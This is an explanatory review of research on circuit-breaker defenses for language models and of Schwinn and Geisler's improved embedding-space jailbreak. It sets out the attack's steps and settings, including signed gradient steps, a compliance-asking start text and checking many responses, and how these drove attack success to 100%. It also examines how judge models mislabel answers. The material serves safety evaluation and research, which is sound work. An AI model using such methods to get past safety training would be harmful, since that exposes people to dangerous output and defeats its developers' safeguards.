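# Schwinn and Geisler's critique of the robustness claims for circuit breakers

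## The circuit-breaker defense and its original test

Circuit breakers are a family of defenses that retrain a language model so that its internal computation breaks down when it begins to produce harmful text. Researchers at the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety introduced them in June 2024. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that two openly available models withstood a wide range of attacks far better with this training than without it. One of the attacks altered the numbers into which a model converts text, rather than the text itself. In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler of the Technical University of Munich changed that attack in three ways and got harmful answers from both models on 100% of the requests.

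### Tokens, embeddings and attacks

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, in a table. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (32 in each of the two models at issue), and each layer turns the lists it receives into new ones. These intermediate lists are the model's internal representations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

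Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning them on examples and human judgments. Attackers have found many ways around this refusal training, known as jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks target the first few words of the answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model that has begun with an agreeable phrase tends to comply. Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training makes a refusal likely, but that the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets it past the refusal.

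What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. The user of a commercial chatbot can only type, so they are limited to text-only attacks, which consist of real tokens that a user could type. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has white-box access. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and they can skip the tokenizer and feed the model embeddings of their own making. The vocabulary supplies a limited number of embeddings, one per token, but an embedding-space attack can use any list of numbers of the right length, including lists that correspond to no word in any language. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) proposed this attack as a way to probe open-weight models, and Zou and colleagues cite it for the version they ran. Leo Schwinn, the paper's first author, later disputed their result.

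Zou and colleagues took their test requests and scoring method from *HarmBench*, a public test suite for comparing attacks and defenses that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had released a few months earlier. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them purely textual, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that draw out the harmful behavior. A version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned as a judge decides every case except those about copyright. It counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so a program for recording keystrokes counts even if the code does not run. ASR therefore measures whether the safeguard failed, but gives little indication of how useful the answer would be to a criminal.

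### Representation Rerouting

The training method Zou and colleagues tested, Representation Rerouting (RR), starts with two copies of the same model. One stays frozen as a reference. The other receives adapters, small sets of extra trainable weights, in all linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20, and training changes only the adapters.

The method needs two collections of text. For the circuit breaker set, which holds harmful material, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests with answers. They discarded every sample worded too much like HarmBench's standard behaviors, so that the later test would not repeat the training data. The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse. The model should keep working as before on this text.

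Llama-3 needed additional training data because it already refuses most harmful requests. A harmful request would tend to put it in a refusing state, but the training has to target the state that comes after a refusal has failed. The researchers therefore added samples that contained the harmful answer without the request, and they put refusals into the retain set. Without the added samples, average ASR over six attacks was 5.8% instead of 2.5%. Leaving out the refusals lowered ASR to 0.6%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

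At each training step both copies process a batch from each collection, and the method compares their internal representations. For harmful text the quantity to reduce is the rerouting loss:

rerouting loss = ReLU( cosine similarity of the old and the new representation )

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss is positive while the new representation still points partly in the old direction, and zero once the two are at right angles or further apart. The formula doesn't specify where the new representation should go, which explains why a model with circuit breakers, when attacked, typically starts on a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing representations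 toward a fixed random direction, but on Llama-3 that training failed to converge.

For harmless text the quantity to reduce is the retain loss:

retain loss = L2 distance between the old and the new representation

This is ordinary straight-line distance, and it penalizes any change at all, in length as well as direction.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change over time. In the paper's example schedule, the rerouting weight at step t of T is α(1 − t/2T) and the retain weight is αt/2T, where T is 150 and α is 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral. For Llama-3, the rerouting weight therefore falls from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rises from 0 to 5. Training concentrates on disrupting the harmful representations early on, and by the last step it gives equal weight to keeping the harmless ones intact. The 150 steps, with 16 samples per batch, took 20 minutes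 on a single GPU.

The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Measurements on the finished Llama-3 model are consistent with that choice. They gave the model the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its representations with those of the original model. The representations differed little at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 on, before the model had generated any tokens. Given a lightly disguised version of a similar prompt, the Mistral model began to answer and stopped only partway through.

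Zou and colleagues call the approach "attack-agnostic". Adversarial training, the main alternative, teaches a model to resist specific attacks and often fails against other kinds. Zou and colleagues argue that all attacks, however varied, must get the model to write harmful text, and that the representations it uses to write that text do not depend on the attack. If training disrupts those representations, the defender does not have to anticipate the attack. They add that a harmful answer takes many steps to write, and the attacker must keep control through all of them.

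The defense's weak point is its assumption that harmful text always arises from representations like those in the training data. If an unusual input leads the model to the same text through different representations, the rerouting loss was never applied to them. One of the paper's own experiments shows how much the training data's coverage of subject matter affects protection. A Llama-3 model trained only on cybercrime samples had an average ASR of 4.4% on cybercrime requests and 80.1% on requests for misinformation. Training on broader categories generalized better. Whether the protection also generalizes to new kinds of input is an empirical question, and the paper's evidence that it does comes from the attacks its authors ran.

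### The reported results

The two RR models are based on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the ASR, in percent, that Zou and colleagues measured for each RR model and its refusal-trained original. They used HarmBench's judge model and checked its verdicts by hand.

| Test condition | Mistral, original | Mistral, RR | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
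| No attack (plain request) | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Manual (jailbreaks written by people) | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN (automated jailbreak writing) | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer (automated jailbreak writing) | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR (a second language model refines the prompt) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG (gradient-guided search over tokens) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
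| Multilingual (translated requests) | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling (attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE (attacker alters internal representations) | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The averages fell by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama-3. They are plain means over all ten rows, including the one without an attack, so a large failure in a single row moves them only moderately. The paper gives no error bars, but the drops are too large and consistent for chance to explain. RR was never trained against any of these attacks. A Mistral model adversarially trained to resist GCG did slightly better than RR on GCG itself (7.8%) but far worse on prefilling (46.9%) and PAIR (59.9%).

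Circuit breakers appeared to reduce capability only slightly. MT-Bench scores went from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and went from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. However, in *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested models with circuit breakers on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and found gibberish in 77% of Llama-3's responses and 22.1% of Mistral's. They were promoting a rival defense, and their figures describe these borderline requests rather than everyday use, but standard capability tests include few such requests.

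The same paper presents a third model, Cygnet, which is easy to confuse with the RR models. Gray Swan made it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by combining circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal representations. Its ASR was 0.0% in every row except the embedding-space attack, where it was 7.9%, and its capability scores were higher than those of the original Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler's 100% figure applies only to the two RR models. Because Cygnet combines several methods, its 0.0% results are not evidence about Representation Rerouting alone.

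### The original embedding-space attack

The appendix to the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference describes the disputed attack in enough detail to follow it step by step. The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and appends 20 extra embeddings, which the attack is free to change. Their starting values are the embeddings of a string of 20 "x" tokens, which Zou and colleagues found to be a good place to begin. The attacker also fixes a target response, an opening in which the model agrees to help. The attack then looks for values of the 20 embeddings that make this opening as probable as possible, by minimizing

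attack loss = −log p( target response | request, 20 embeddings )

The text-only attack GCG minimizes the same loss, but it has to swap one real token for another and test the candidates. An embedding attack can instead use the gradient to adjust every number in the embeddings continuously.

The optimization ran for at most 500 steps of plain gradient descent. Each step changed the embeddings by the gradient times a constant learning rate, 0.0001 for Mistral and 0.001 for Llama-3. The optimization stopped early once the loss fell below 0.05 for Mistral or 0.01 for Llama-3, because continuing after the attack had already worked sometimes made the answers incoherent, and an incoherent answer does not count as a success.

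These settings limit how far the attack can move the embeddings. Over 500 steps, the Mistral embeddings can move at most 0.05 times the largest gradient (500 × 0.0001), and for Llama-3 the factor is 0.5. Where gradients are small, the embeddings end up close to the string of x's they started from. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues compared four update rules for embedding-space attacks and chose a different one from the rule used here. Theirs uses only the sign of each gradient component, so its steps have a fixed size.

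The attack had an ASR of 92.1% on the original Mistral model and 80.4% on the original Llama-3, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% on their RR versions. The high figures show that the attack was functional, but the defense may not account for the whole difference. Settings that suffice against an undefended model may be inadequate against one whose internals have changed, so a low ASR could result from either a robust model or a search that stopped too soon.

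An attacker who can set embeddings freely can imitate any text prompt, since every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings. The best possible embedding-space attack is therefore at least as strong as the best text-only attack. In the table, however, PAIR reached 23.3% and TAP-Transfer 17.5% on the Mistral RR model, both above the embedding-space attack's 15.7%. The comparison is not exact, because PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt and the embedding-space attack controlled only 20 added positions. But it suggests that an attacker who can set embeddings freely could do noticeably better than 15.7%.

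This gap matters because Zou and colleagues described attacks on embeddings and internal representations as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". The caption of their results table also calls the embedding-space attack an "unrealistically strong threat model". A threat model is the set of assumptions about what attackers can see and change, and what resources they have. The two descriptions are compatible, since a defense that holds against an attacker with more power than any real user should also hold against real users. But this follows only if the attack makes full use of that power. An attacker who can choose any embeddings but takes 500 small steps from a single starting point may use very little of it.

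## How the attack was changed and what it then achieved

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted the embedding-space attack's low ASR, which was 15.7% on one RR model and 9.6% on the other. The attack could move the embeddings any distance, and earlier findings in other domains indicated that an unlimited attack on continuous inputs should succeed 100% of the time. The low ASR therefore suggested that the attack was weak. Schwinn and Geisler granted that the earlier findings might not apply directly to language models, so they improved the attack and ran it again.

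### Warning signs of a weak attack

The rule comes largely from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, say, "cat" or "dog". Attackers can make these programs err with changes too small for a person to notice, and researchers usually test a defense against changes up to a fixed size. Without a size limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and no defense can keep the label from changing, so an attack that still fails must be flawed.

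Attacks that follow gradients often fail because a defense has spoiled the gradients, even though inputs that fool the model still exist. A defense that relies on this effect, called gradient masking, looks strong until someone searches for those inputs in a different way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed five behaviors that point to it. One is that an attack allowed to change the input without limit still succeeds less than 100% of the time. Another is that an attack without access to the model's internals beats an attack with full access, although the second attacker can do everything the first can. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on spoiled gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

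Schwinn and Geisler cite a 2018 note by Athalye and Carlini for guidance on spotting unusually high robustness claims. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* attacked two defenses for image classifiers. One replaced random pixels with nearby ones and then cleaned up the picture, and the other used a trained network to remove noise. Existing techniques reduced the accuracy of both classifiers to 0%, and a standard, unmodified attack was enough to defeat the noise-removing network. That network's developers had claimed security only against attackers who don't know the defense is there. Athalye and Carlini consider this kind of security useless in practice because a serious attacker would allow for a defense.

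By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defenses against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they selected, using only tools that other researchers had already published. One of these defenses detected manipulated recordings in speech recognition. Its developers had tried an attack with no limit on the added noise, and the attack often failed. Tramèr and colleagues were confident from this alone that the test contained an error, because enough noise must make any recording unrecognizable. They implemented the attack as the developers had described it, and it succeeded every time.

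The original results for circuit breakers contain two further signs of this kind, which Schwinn and Geisler do not mention. First, the embedding-space attack had a success rate below 100% even on the two models without circuit breakers, and on both it did worse than prefilling, which involves no optimization. Second, PAIR and TAP-Transfer did better than the embedding-space attack on the Mistral RR model, although both are text-only attacks that don't use gradients.

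These signs are suggestive but not conclusive. TAP-Transfer's lead is less than two points, and on the Llama-3 RR model the embedding-space attack did better than every text-only attack. But the text-only attacks did better on Mistral, where Zou and colleagues had used a learning rate ten times smaller than on Llama-3.

There is also a good reason why the rule might fail for language models. A classifier always outputs some label, so an unlimited attacker only has to find an input that gets a different one, whereas a language model has to write a long, coherent answer. If Representation Rerouting had removed the model's ability to write harmful text, no choice of embeddings could bring it back, and a low ASR would be the correct result.

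Results from other language models suggested otherwise. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) used an embedding-space attack to make Llama-2-7B-chat begin its reply with the agreeable opening they wanted. It worked in 100% of cases and took fewer than nine steps on average. But an agreeable opening is a weaker result than a harmful answer, especially for RR models, which often begin to comply and then produce gibberish.

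In the same paper, the researchers warned that language-model defenses would repeat the history of defenses for image classifiers. Their example was a defense with a mathematical guarantee, in which a second model checks every part of a prompt for harmful instructions. They got past the check in less than a day by wording the request vaguely and letting the attack supply the rest. They did not evaluate the defense fully, but a single counterexample is enough to break a guarantee.

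### The three changes

Schwinn and Geisler modified the code that Zou and colleagues had released. They kept the original learning rates, early-stopping rule and evaluation script, and did not tune any settings. Each of their changes addresses a different way the original attack could miss a harmful answer.

The first change concerns the size of the steps. Schwinn and Geisler observed that the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. It used plain gradient descent:

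new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

They replaced this with signed gradient descent:

new value = old value − learning rate × sign(gradient)

The sign is +1 or −1 (or 0 if the gradient is exactly zero), so every step has the same length however small the gradient is.

Suppose, for illustration, that the learning rate is 0.001 and the gradient for one coordinate stays at 0.001. Each plain step moves the coordinate by 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 0.0005 over 500 steps. Each signed step moves it by 0.001, or 0.5 over 500 steps, which is a thousand times as far. Real gradients change in size and direction, and some coordinates move back and forth, so the difference in practice may be smaller or larger.

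Schwinn's earlier work had already supported the use of signed steps. In the 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues reported that attacks without the sign also worked but needed about ten times as many steps. That matters little for an attack that needs only nine signed steps, but one that needs 100 would take about 1,000 without the sign, twice the limit that Zou and colleagues had set. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues found signed steps more stable than the alternatives, including momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent.

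Image researchers had met the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense that combined several classifiers. Its developers had reported 48% accuracy under attack, but tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%. Athalye and colleagues had written that the choice of optimizer matters far less than using an iterative attack at all, but they ran their attacks until the results settled, for up to 10,000 steps. With a cap of 500 steps and a low learning rate, the choice of step rule can determine whether the search makes progress.

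The second change was to the attack's starting point, which Zou and colleagues had set to the embeddings of a string of "x" tokens. Schwinn and Geisler found that the model could then produce the agreeable opening and go on with more x's. The attack loss covers only the opening, so it could be low enough to trigger the early stop even though the attack had failed. The judge model, however, would not count a row of x's as a harmful answer.

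Tramèr and colleagues say that tests of defenses often use a loss that is a poor proxy for success, in which case even a perfect optimizer may produce a failed attack. Schwinn and Geisler kept the loss but changed the starting text to a few English sentences that ask the model to comply and mention a research purpose. The optimization can change the embeddings of these sentences freely, so the final embeddings need not correspond to any words. Schwinn and Geisler used the first sentences they tried and did not look for better ones.

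This change complicates the comparison in two ways. The new text has 33 words, so the attack can adjust more than 30 embeddings instead of the original 20. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, adjusting more embeddings helped attacks on individual requests against Llama 2 but made no considerable difference on the other models, so the effect here is hard to predict. The new text is also a mild jailbreak. It probably contributes little by itself, since jailbreaks written by people had an ASR of only 6.8% and 0.0% on the RR models, but Schwinn and Geisler don't report an ASR for the text without optimization.

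The third change was to check the model's responses throughout the optimization. The original test used only the response at the end. Schwinn and Geisler had the model write a response after every 5 steps, for a total of 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful.

An attack does not always work best at the end of its optimization. Zou and colleagues stopped early to avoid running past the best point, but they based the stop on the loss, which is an imperfect measure of answer quality. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues also found that when they optimized one attack for many requests at once, the final version was less successful than earlier ones. For attacks on single requests, prompting the model repeatedly during the optimization raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%. They measured success by the absence of typical refusal phrases,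 a looser standard than the HarmBench judge's.

Counting a success at any step was also an established practice in work on images. Tramèr and colleagues combined it with a corrected loss and several restarts to reduce a defense's accuracy under attack from the reported 57% to below 5%. Schwinn and Geisler could also have used restarts, which repeat the whole optimization from new random starting points, but checking intermediate steps took less computation and was sufficient. It also gives the attacker 20 chances to succeed instead of the one in the original test, which affects how the resulting ASR compares with the original figures.

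### The results

The table shows the ASR, in percent, for the original attack and for the two versions that Schwinn and Geisler tested.

| Version of the embedding-space attack | Mistral, RR | Llama-3, RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Signed gradient descent and new starting text | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100 | 100 |

The middle row is the most direct evidence against the original evaluation. The attack there still gets only one response per request, and according to Schwinn and Geisler the first two changes require no extra computation, but the ASR was 3.6 times the original figure for Mistral and 5.4 times for Llama-3. The two changes were tested together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Gradients from the RR models were good enough to guide a successful attack, so the attacker did not need a new kind of search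 to overcome any gradient masking the defense caused.

At one response per request, the RR models still resisted the improved attack more than 40% of the time. The original attack had succeeded against their undefended counterparts on 92.1% and 80.4% of requests, so circuit breakers may still have offered some protection. Schwinn and Geisler do not report the improved attack's single-response ASR on those counterparts, which a proper comparison would need. The third change removed the remaining resistance, raising ASR by 42.8 points for Mistral and 48.3 for Llama-3, about half of the total increase.

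In the abstract, Schwinn and Geisler put the total increase in attack success rate at "more than 80%", by which they mean percentage points. The rate rose by 84.3 points on Mistral, to more than six times its original level, and by 90.4 points on Llama-3, to more than ten times its original level.

A second research group, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, later also attacked a circuit-breaker model through its embeddings and reached a similar ASR of 95% (*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, December 2024).

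Schwinn and Geisler also ran the full attack, with 20 responses per request, on three models without circuit breakers: Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The ASR was 100% on each, and they stress that the vulnerability is not unique to circuit breakers. None of the three is the exact model from which Zou and colleagues built an RR model, but the ASR was the same with and without the defense. Because every model scored 100%, the test could not have detected a smaller effect of the defense, such as making harmful answers rarer or harder to obtain.

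## What the 100% figure measures

Schwinn and Geisler's 100% figures count the best of 20 responses per request and rely on the judge model's verdicts. The original test allowed one response per request, and people checked the verdicts. Both differences tend to raise the newer figures.

### Who could carry out the attack

The two groups agree that an embedding-space attack is unrealistically strong against a model that runs on a company's servers. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack relevant mainly to open-weight models, but they also recommend it as a sanity check.

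*Soft Prompt Threats* argues for treating the embedding attack as a real threat. Schwinn and colleagues point out that much misuse, such as spreading dangerous information or trying to influence elections, requires no commercial service. People can run open-weight models on consumer hardware, and in May 2024 one such model, Llama-3-70b-Instruct, ranked sixth on a popular leaderboard of language models. The attack is also fast. It took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, while every text-only attack they timed took more than 200 seconds. An attacker doesn't need to run a new optimization for each request. When Schwinn and colleagues optimized a single set of embeddings on half of HarmBench's standard behaviors and tried it on the other half, the ASR was 97.5% on the Mistral RR model and 96.25% on the Llama-3 RR model.

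They also tried to turn embedding attacks into ordinary text, which would matter for models on company servers. Replacing each optimized embedding with that of the nearest real token did not produce a working attack, but asking a compromised Llama 2 model to write jailbreaks did. With 200 of these jailbreaks per request, the ASR was 43.6%, compared with 0% when they asked the same model for jailbreaks without attacking it first. They report no such experiment with the RR models.

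Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 2. Fine-tuning for 50 steps gave an ASR of 88.8% on requests not used in training. A single set of optimized embeddings reached the same level after 9 steps and 91.6% after 20, with less memory and without examples of harmful answers. The embedding-space attack can therefore be more efficient, but a gap of less than three points, on one model and after one short fine-tuning run, is weak evidence that it is more powerful.

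An attacker who wants harmful text has an even simpler option than attacking the RR models, because the original models are freely available without circuit breakers. The original Mistral model complied with 57.8% of the harmful requests that Zou and colleagues made without using an attack. The embedding-space attack on the RR models therefore adds little practical danger.

The embedding-space attack's value as a test doesn't depend on how dangerous it is in practice. Zou and colleagues had presented such attacks as a proxy for the worst an attacker could do. The most successful attack possible sets that worst case, so a single attack that works is enough to refute a low estimate, even though few people would use it and it also works on models without the defense. Zou and colleagues did not claim complete robustness. They reported that attacks succeeded on about one request in six on Mistral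 and one in ten on Llama-3, but those figures were much too low as estimates of the worst case.

The 100% figure can't rank defenses, because every model tested received the same score. A ranking needs a measure on which models can differ, such as the effort a successful attack takes. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which Schwinn and Geisler co-authored, recommends comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. The same principle would work for defenses, but the existing experiments don't provide the numbers needed. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues allowed the attack 2,000 steps on the RR models and 200 on the others, which might suggest that circuit breakers make attacks take more effort. But they don't report how many of the 2,000 steps were necessary, and the July 2024 test used 20 responses at intervals of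 five steps, which cover only 100 steps.

The number of steps an attack needs could also be a misleading measure of robustness. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post and measured how likely each was to begin with the "Sure, here's" opening that HarmBench supplies as a target. Models with circuit breakers were extremely unlikely to produce this opening, probably because their training data contained similar openings. An attack that aims for such an opening may therefore need extra steps against these models for reasons largely unrelated to the harmful content that follows.

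### One success in 20 responses

Counting the best of many responses changes what an ASR measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an earlier study that reported an ASR of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The study counted the best of 392 responses per request for the new attack, but only a single response for GCG. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, set the model to choose its words very randomly, and collected 50 responses to each. The judge found at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. They note that some of the requests were fairly innocuous, but repetition alone still produced a higher rate than many elaborate jailbreaks do.

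If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K responses is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each response has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 responses is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. By the same formula, if every request had the same chance of success, the original figures of 15.7% and 9.6% per response would become 97% and 87% over 20 responses. If the original attack instead always succeeded on the same 15.7% of requests and never on the rest, extra responses would make no difference. Schwinn and Geisler did not rerun the original attack with 20 responses, so where its success rate would fall between these extremes is unknown.

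For their improved attack, the result rules out the second extreme. The attack failed on about half of the requests when it had one response per request, but on none when it had 20. If the judge was right, there was no group of requests that the RR models could refuse reliably. If responses were independent and each had a 10% chance of success on every request, about 12% of requests would have had no success in 20 responses, so the typical chance must have been higher.

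The 20 responses were not independent, because they came from successive stages of one optimization. Neighboring responses started from similar embeddings, so the 20 responses count as fewer than 20 separate attempts. Later responses also came after more optimization steps, which raised their chance of success. The formula therefore shows how strongly repetition can affect an ASR, but it cannot be used to predict the result of this test.

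Whether the best of many responses is the right measure depends on the attacker. Someone running a model at home can generate 20 answers, read them and keep the one that works. No company sees the failed attempts, and the attacker needs to get a dangerous instruction only once. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar argument in *Soft Prompt Threats*, where they introduced the measure mainly for models trained to forget specific information. They reason that such a model shouldn't reveal the information even on the twentieth attempt. The same reasoning applies to claims about worst-case robustness.

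The measure suits a commercial service less well. Beyer and colleagues note that a provider could detect someone who submits many similar prompts, so an attacker might do better with one prompt that works reliably. They say that researchers must clearly distinguish tests with one response from tests with many. Schwinn and Geisler do so in their results table, which has a separate row for each, but the total increase in their abstract compares 20 responses with one.

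Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that require a model's weights from their analysis, but their reasoning about counting applies to any repeated attempt. They also exempt tests meant as an "existence proof" that a failure can happen, and the 100% figure is legitimate for that purpose. But using it to measure how much worse the RR models are than the original test suggested compares unlike quantities. The single-response rates, 57.2% and 51.7%, are the better guide.

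### How reliable the verdicts are

Schwinn and Geisler checked only small samples of the judge model's labels by hand. Among 20 randomly chosen responses, they found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful. Among 20 responses that the judge had labeled harmless, they found three that were harmful. They concluded that the judge had probably not overestimated the ASR.

The samples support this conclusion when each request gets a single response. If the first sample consisted of responses judged harmful, which Schwinn and Geisler don't state explicitly, then 5% of the harmful verdicts and 15% of the harmless ones would be wrong. Correcting for both would raise the rates slightly, from 57.2% to about 61% on Mistral and from 51.7% to about 56% on Llama-3.

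When one success in 20 responses is enough, the judge's false positives and false negatives no longer cancel out. A false negative usually doesn't lower the attacker's score, because another response may still count, but a single false positive can turn a complete failure into a success. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless responses 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). A model that never produced anything harmful would then have an ASR of 64%.

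A sample of 20 with one error is also too small to establish that the error rate is 5%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Over 20 independent responses, the false success rate would be under 3% at the lower limit and over 99% at the upper limit.

Schwinn and Geisler reply that the false positive did not affect the result for that request, because several other responses to it were genuinely harmful. This is the right kind of check, since one harmful response is enough for a request to count as a success, but they describe it for only one request. To confirm the 100%, someone would have to read at least one harmful response to every request, which would take far less work than checking all 20 responses to each.

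Later research gives more reason to do so. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study from Schwinn's group, compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels on responses from four language models under five text-only attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge correctly classified as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and up to 58% of those from a larger model, Gemma-27B. These figures understate the judges' accuracy in everyday use, because the researchers labeled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded plain refusals that are easy to classify. But the best of 20 responses is also selected because a judge flagged it.

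The study found that when an attack generates many variants and keeps the best, much of its apparent success can come from the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest attack success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterward. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Schwinn and Geisler generate 20 responses, which would allow this, but they report only whether at least one succeeded.

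Responses from models with circuit breakers may be especially hard to judge. RR models often start to comply before they produce gibberish, so the start of a response can resemble a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not include circuit breakers but lists them as a defense that could make the judges less accurate. Beyer and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues (2025), who found that judges produce more false positives on models with circuit breakers than on other models. Beyer and colleagues also compared HarmBench's judge with a stricter one, StrongREJECT, on more than five million responses, and the gap between the two varied by up to 24 points from one model to another. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defense check about 100 verdicts by hand.

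Wording can mislead judges too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic language alone shifted their preferences by up to 98%. The judges were asked which of two sources was safer, while HarmBench asks a yes-or-no question, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Combining several judges reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

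### What the original attack really achieved

Differences in judging also affect the comparison at one response per request. The original 15.7% and 9.6% reflect the manual check, which the 57.2% and 51.7% lack. If the judge produces many false positives on RR models, part of the increase may come from the missing check rather than the better attack.

There is evidence of this for Llama-3. A researcher outside both groups ran the embedding-space attack on 50 requests, using the code that Zou and colleagues had released. On the Llama-3 RR model, the judge model gave an ASR of 50% when the extra embeddings came after the request, as in the original test, and 56% when they came before it. On the original Llama-3 model, the same attack reached 81%, close to the published 80.4%. The researcher first suspected a mistake, but later attributed the gap between the RR model's results and the published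 9.6% to the manual filtering. If so, the judge's errors were concentrated on the model with circuit breakers, in line with the finding by Hughes and colleagues.

The 50% is close to the 51.7% that Schwinn and Geisler obtained after changing the step rule and the starting text. If the 50% is accurate, these changes contributed almost nothing on Llama-3, and the apparent rise came from how the two groups judged the answers. With 50 requests, however, the true rate could be between about 36% and 64%. The judging explanation also requires that people rejected about four in five of the judge's harmful verdicts, whereas Schwinn and Geisler found one false positive in their sample of 20. Both findings could be true if the original attack produced far more text that only looked harmful, but nobody has published a hand-checked comparison of the two attacks on the same requests.

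For Mistral, however, missing manual checks seem unlikely to explain the whole rise to 57.2%. In the unreviewed preprint *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, Nafis repeated the original attack on the Mistral RR model and obtained 18.3%, close to the published 15.7%. Nafis relied on the judge model for this figure and found 3 errors in 50 verdicts checked by hand. The replication was not exact, because Nafis lists a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the published value for Mistral. If Nafis did use that rate, the result also suggests that a larger learning rate does little to strengthen the original attack unless the step rule or the starting text changes as well.

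Nafis also tried the improved attack, with 1,000 steps and 20 responses per request, and reported 52.8% instead of 100%. Nafis doesn't explain how the 20 responses were combined. If 52.8% is the share of all responses that the judge called harmful, it is close to Schwinn and Geisler's 57.2% for single responses. If it is the share of requests with at least one success, it contradicts their 100%. The judge was wrong in 40 of the 250 cases that Nafis checked, but Nafis doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, so readers can't correct the 52.8% for these errors.

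The rise at one response per request is thus reasonably well supported for Mistral but uncertain for Llama-3. The 100% figures don't depend on the original baseline, and Schwinn and colleagues obtained 100% again on both RR models in *Soft Prompt Threats*. That test used the same judge model and also counted the best of 20 responses, so it confirms that the attack can be repeated but doesn't resolve the questions about judging.

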